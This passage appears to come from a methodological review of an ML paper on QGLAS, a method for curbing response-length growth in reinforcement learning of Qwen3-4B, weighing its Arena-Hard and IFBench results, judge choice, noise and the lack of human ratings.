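*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* applies several of these checks to its own results, which makes it a good case for the whole sequence. The paper aims to stop reinforcement learning from making responses ever longer. In this kind of training, the model writes 16 responses to a prompt and a reward model scores them. Training then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

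Two existing methods, GR³ and GRLC, adjust the scores for length before comparing them with the average, so a good but long response can drop below the average and be discouraged by training. In one test with the reward model, GR³ reversed whether training encouraged or discouraged a response for about 5 percent of responses. The new method, QGLAS, first compares the responses on quality alone, then gives a bonus only to those that are above average and shorter than the typical above-average response. This way, length can change how strongly training encourages a response but not whether it does.

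The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on Arena-Hard version 2. "Quality only" means training with no length control. Length is the average number of tokens, including the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

| Version | Hard prompts: length | Raw | Controlled | Creative writing: length | Raw | Controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6,823 | 15.6 | 15.0 | 2,004 | 16.5 | 18.9 |
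| Quality only | 7,149 | 21.0 | 16.6 | 2,638 | 48.2 | 46.2 |
| GR³ | 5,296 | 17.1 | 14.1 | 1,774 | 45.5 | 44.5 |
| GRLC | 5,447 | 20.1 | 16.9 | 1,668 | 42.5 | 41.2 |
| QGLAS | 5,379 | 20.4 | 17.3 | 1,723 | 50.5 | 48.3 |

These results bear on the claim that training made the responses better. They also bear on the paper's main claim, that QGLAS keeps this improvement while making responses about a third shorter, and does so better than competing methods.

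**Noise.** On hard prompts, training without length control raised the controlled score by only 1.6 points. The bootstrap interval for the trained version alone extends 1.4 points in each direction, so this gain could well be chance. The 27-point gain on creative writing is too large to be chance. QGLAS scores higher than the quality-only version on both controlled scores, by 0.7 and 2.1 points, but the intervals overlap and the researchers don't claim a significant difference. They trained each version three times with different seeds, and the raw scores had standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.9 points. But all the runs used the same test prompts, so these figures don't include noise from the choice of prompts.

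**Equal length.** The researchers tuned the three length-control methods to produce responses of similar average length, then had the judge compare them directly. A score of 50 means no preference. QGLAS scored 58.7 against GR³ and 55.1 against GRLC on hard prompts, and 65.9 and 70.1 on creative writing. It was ahead in all 12 comparisons between versions trained with the same seed. On hard prompts, the direct comparison showed a clearer difference between QGLAS and GRLC than the ordinary scores, which compare each method with the benchmark's baseline. Those scores were only 0.3 points apart, perhaps because both methods lost to the baseline about 80 percent of the time.

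QGLAS also provides evidence on whether training improved the responses. Its output was shorter than the untrained model's on both hard prompts and creative writing, yet its raw scores were 4.8 and 33.9 points higher, respectively. This suggests that longer responses don't explain the gains, but the token counts include the model's reasoning. If the judge saw only the final answers, as is usual, those may have grown while the reasoning shrank. Separate token counts for reasoning and answers would show whether that happened.

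**Another judge.** A large Qwen3.5 model scored the same responses from the four trained versions and ranked them in the same order as GPT-4.1 on both parts. This judge is from the same family as the model under test, but all four versions were trained from that model, so any bias toward the family should affect them about equally. On creative writing, QGLAS's raw lead over the quality-only version was 0.6 points with the Qwen3.5 judge, down from 2.3 with GPT-4.1. The published comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it can't confirm that training helped.

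On IFBench, which doesn't use a judge, the model scored 29.2 before training, 26.9 after training with the quality-only version, and 26.0 after training with QGLAS. GR³ and GRLC scored lower, at 25.1 and 24.8. Most of the 3.2-point drop with QGLAS therefore came from the training itself, and shortening the responses accounted for only 0.9 points.

The researchers' headline figure is that QGLAS retains 102 percent of the improvement from quality-only training, based on the average of IFBench and the two Arena-Hard scores. Creative writing accounts for 91 percent of the net improvement in that average. QGLAS scored slightly lower than the quality-only version on the other two tests, but its lead on creative writing made up the difference. The smaller lead found with the second judge would not have been enough to do so.

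**Human raters.** The evidence is strong with both judges that QGLAS beats GR³ and GRLC at similar lengths. QGLAS and quality-only training look about equal, though QGLAS could be slightly worse. But the paper has no human ratings, so we still don't know whether people would prefer the trained model's stories to the original's. A few hundred human comparisons of equal-length stories would be the most useful addition.
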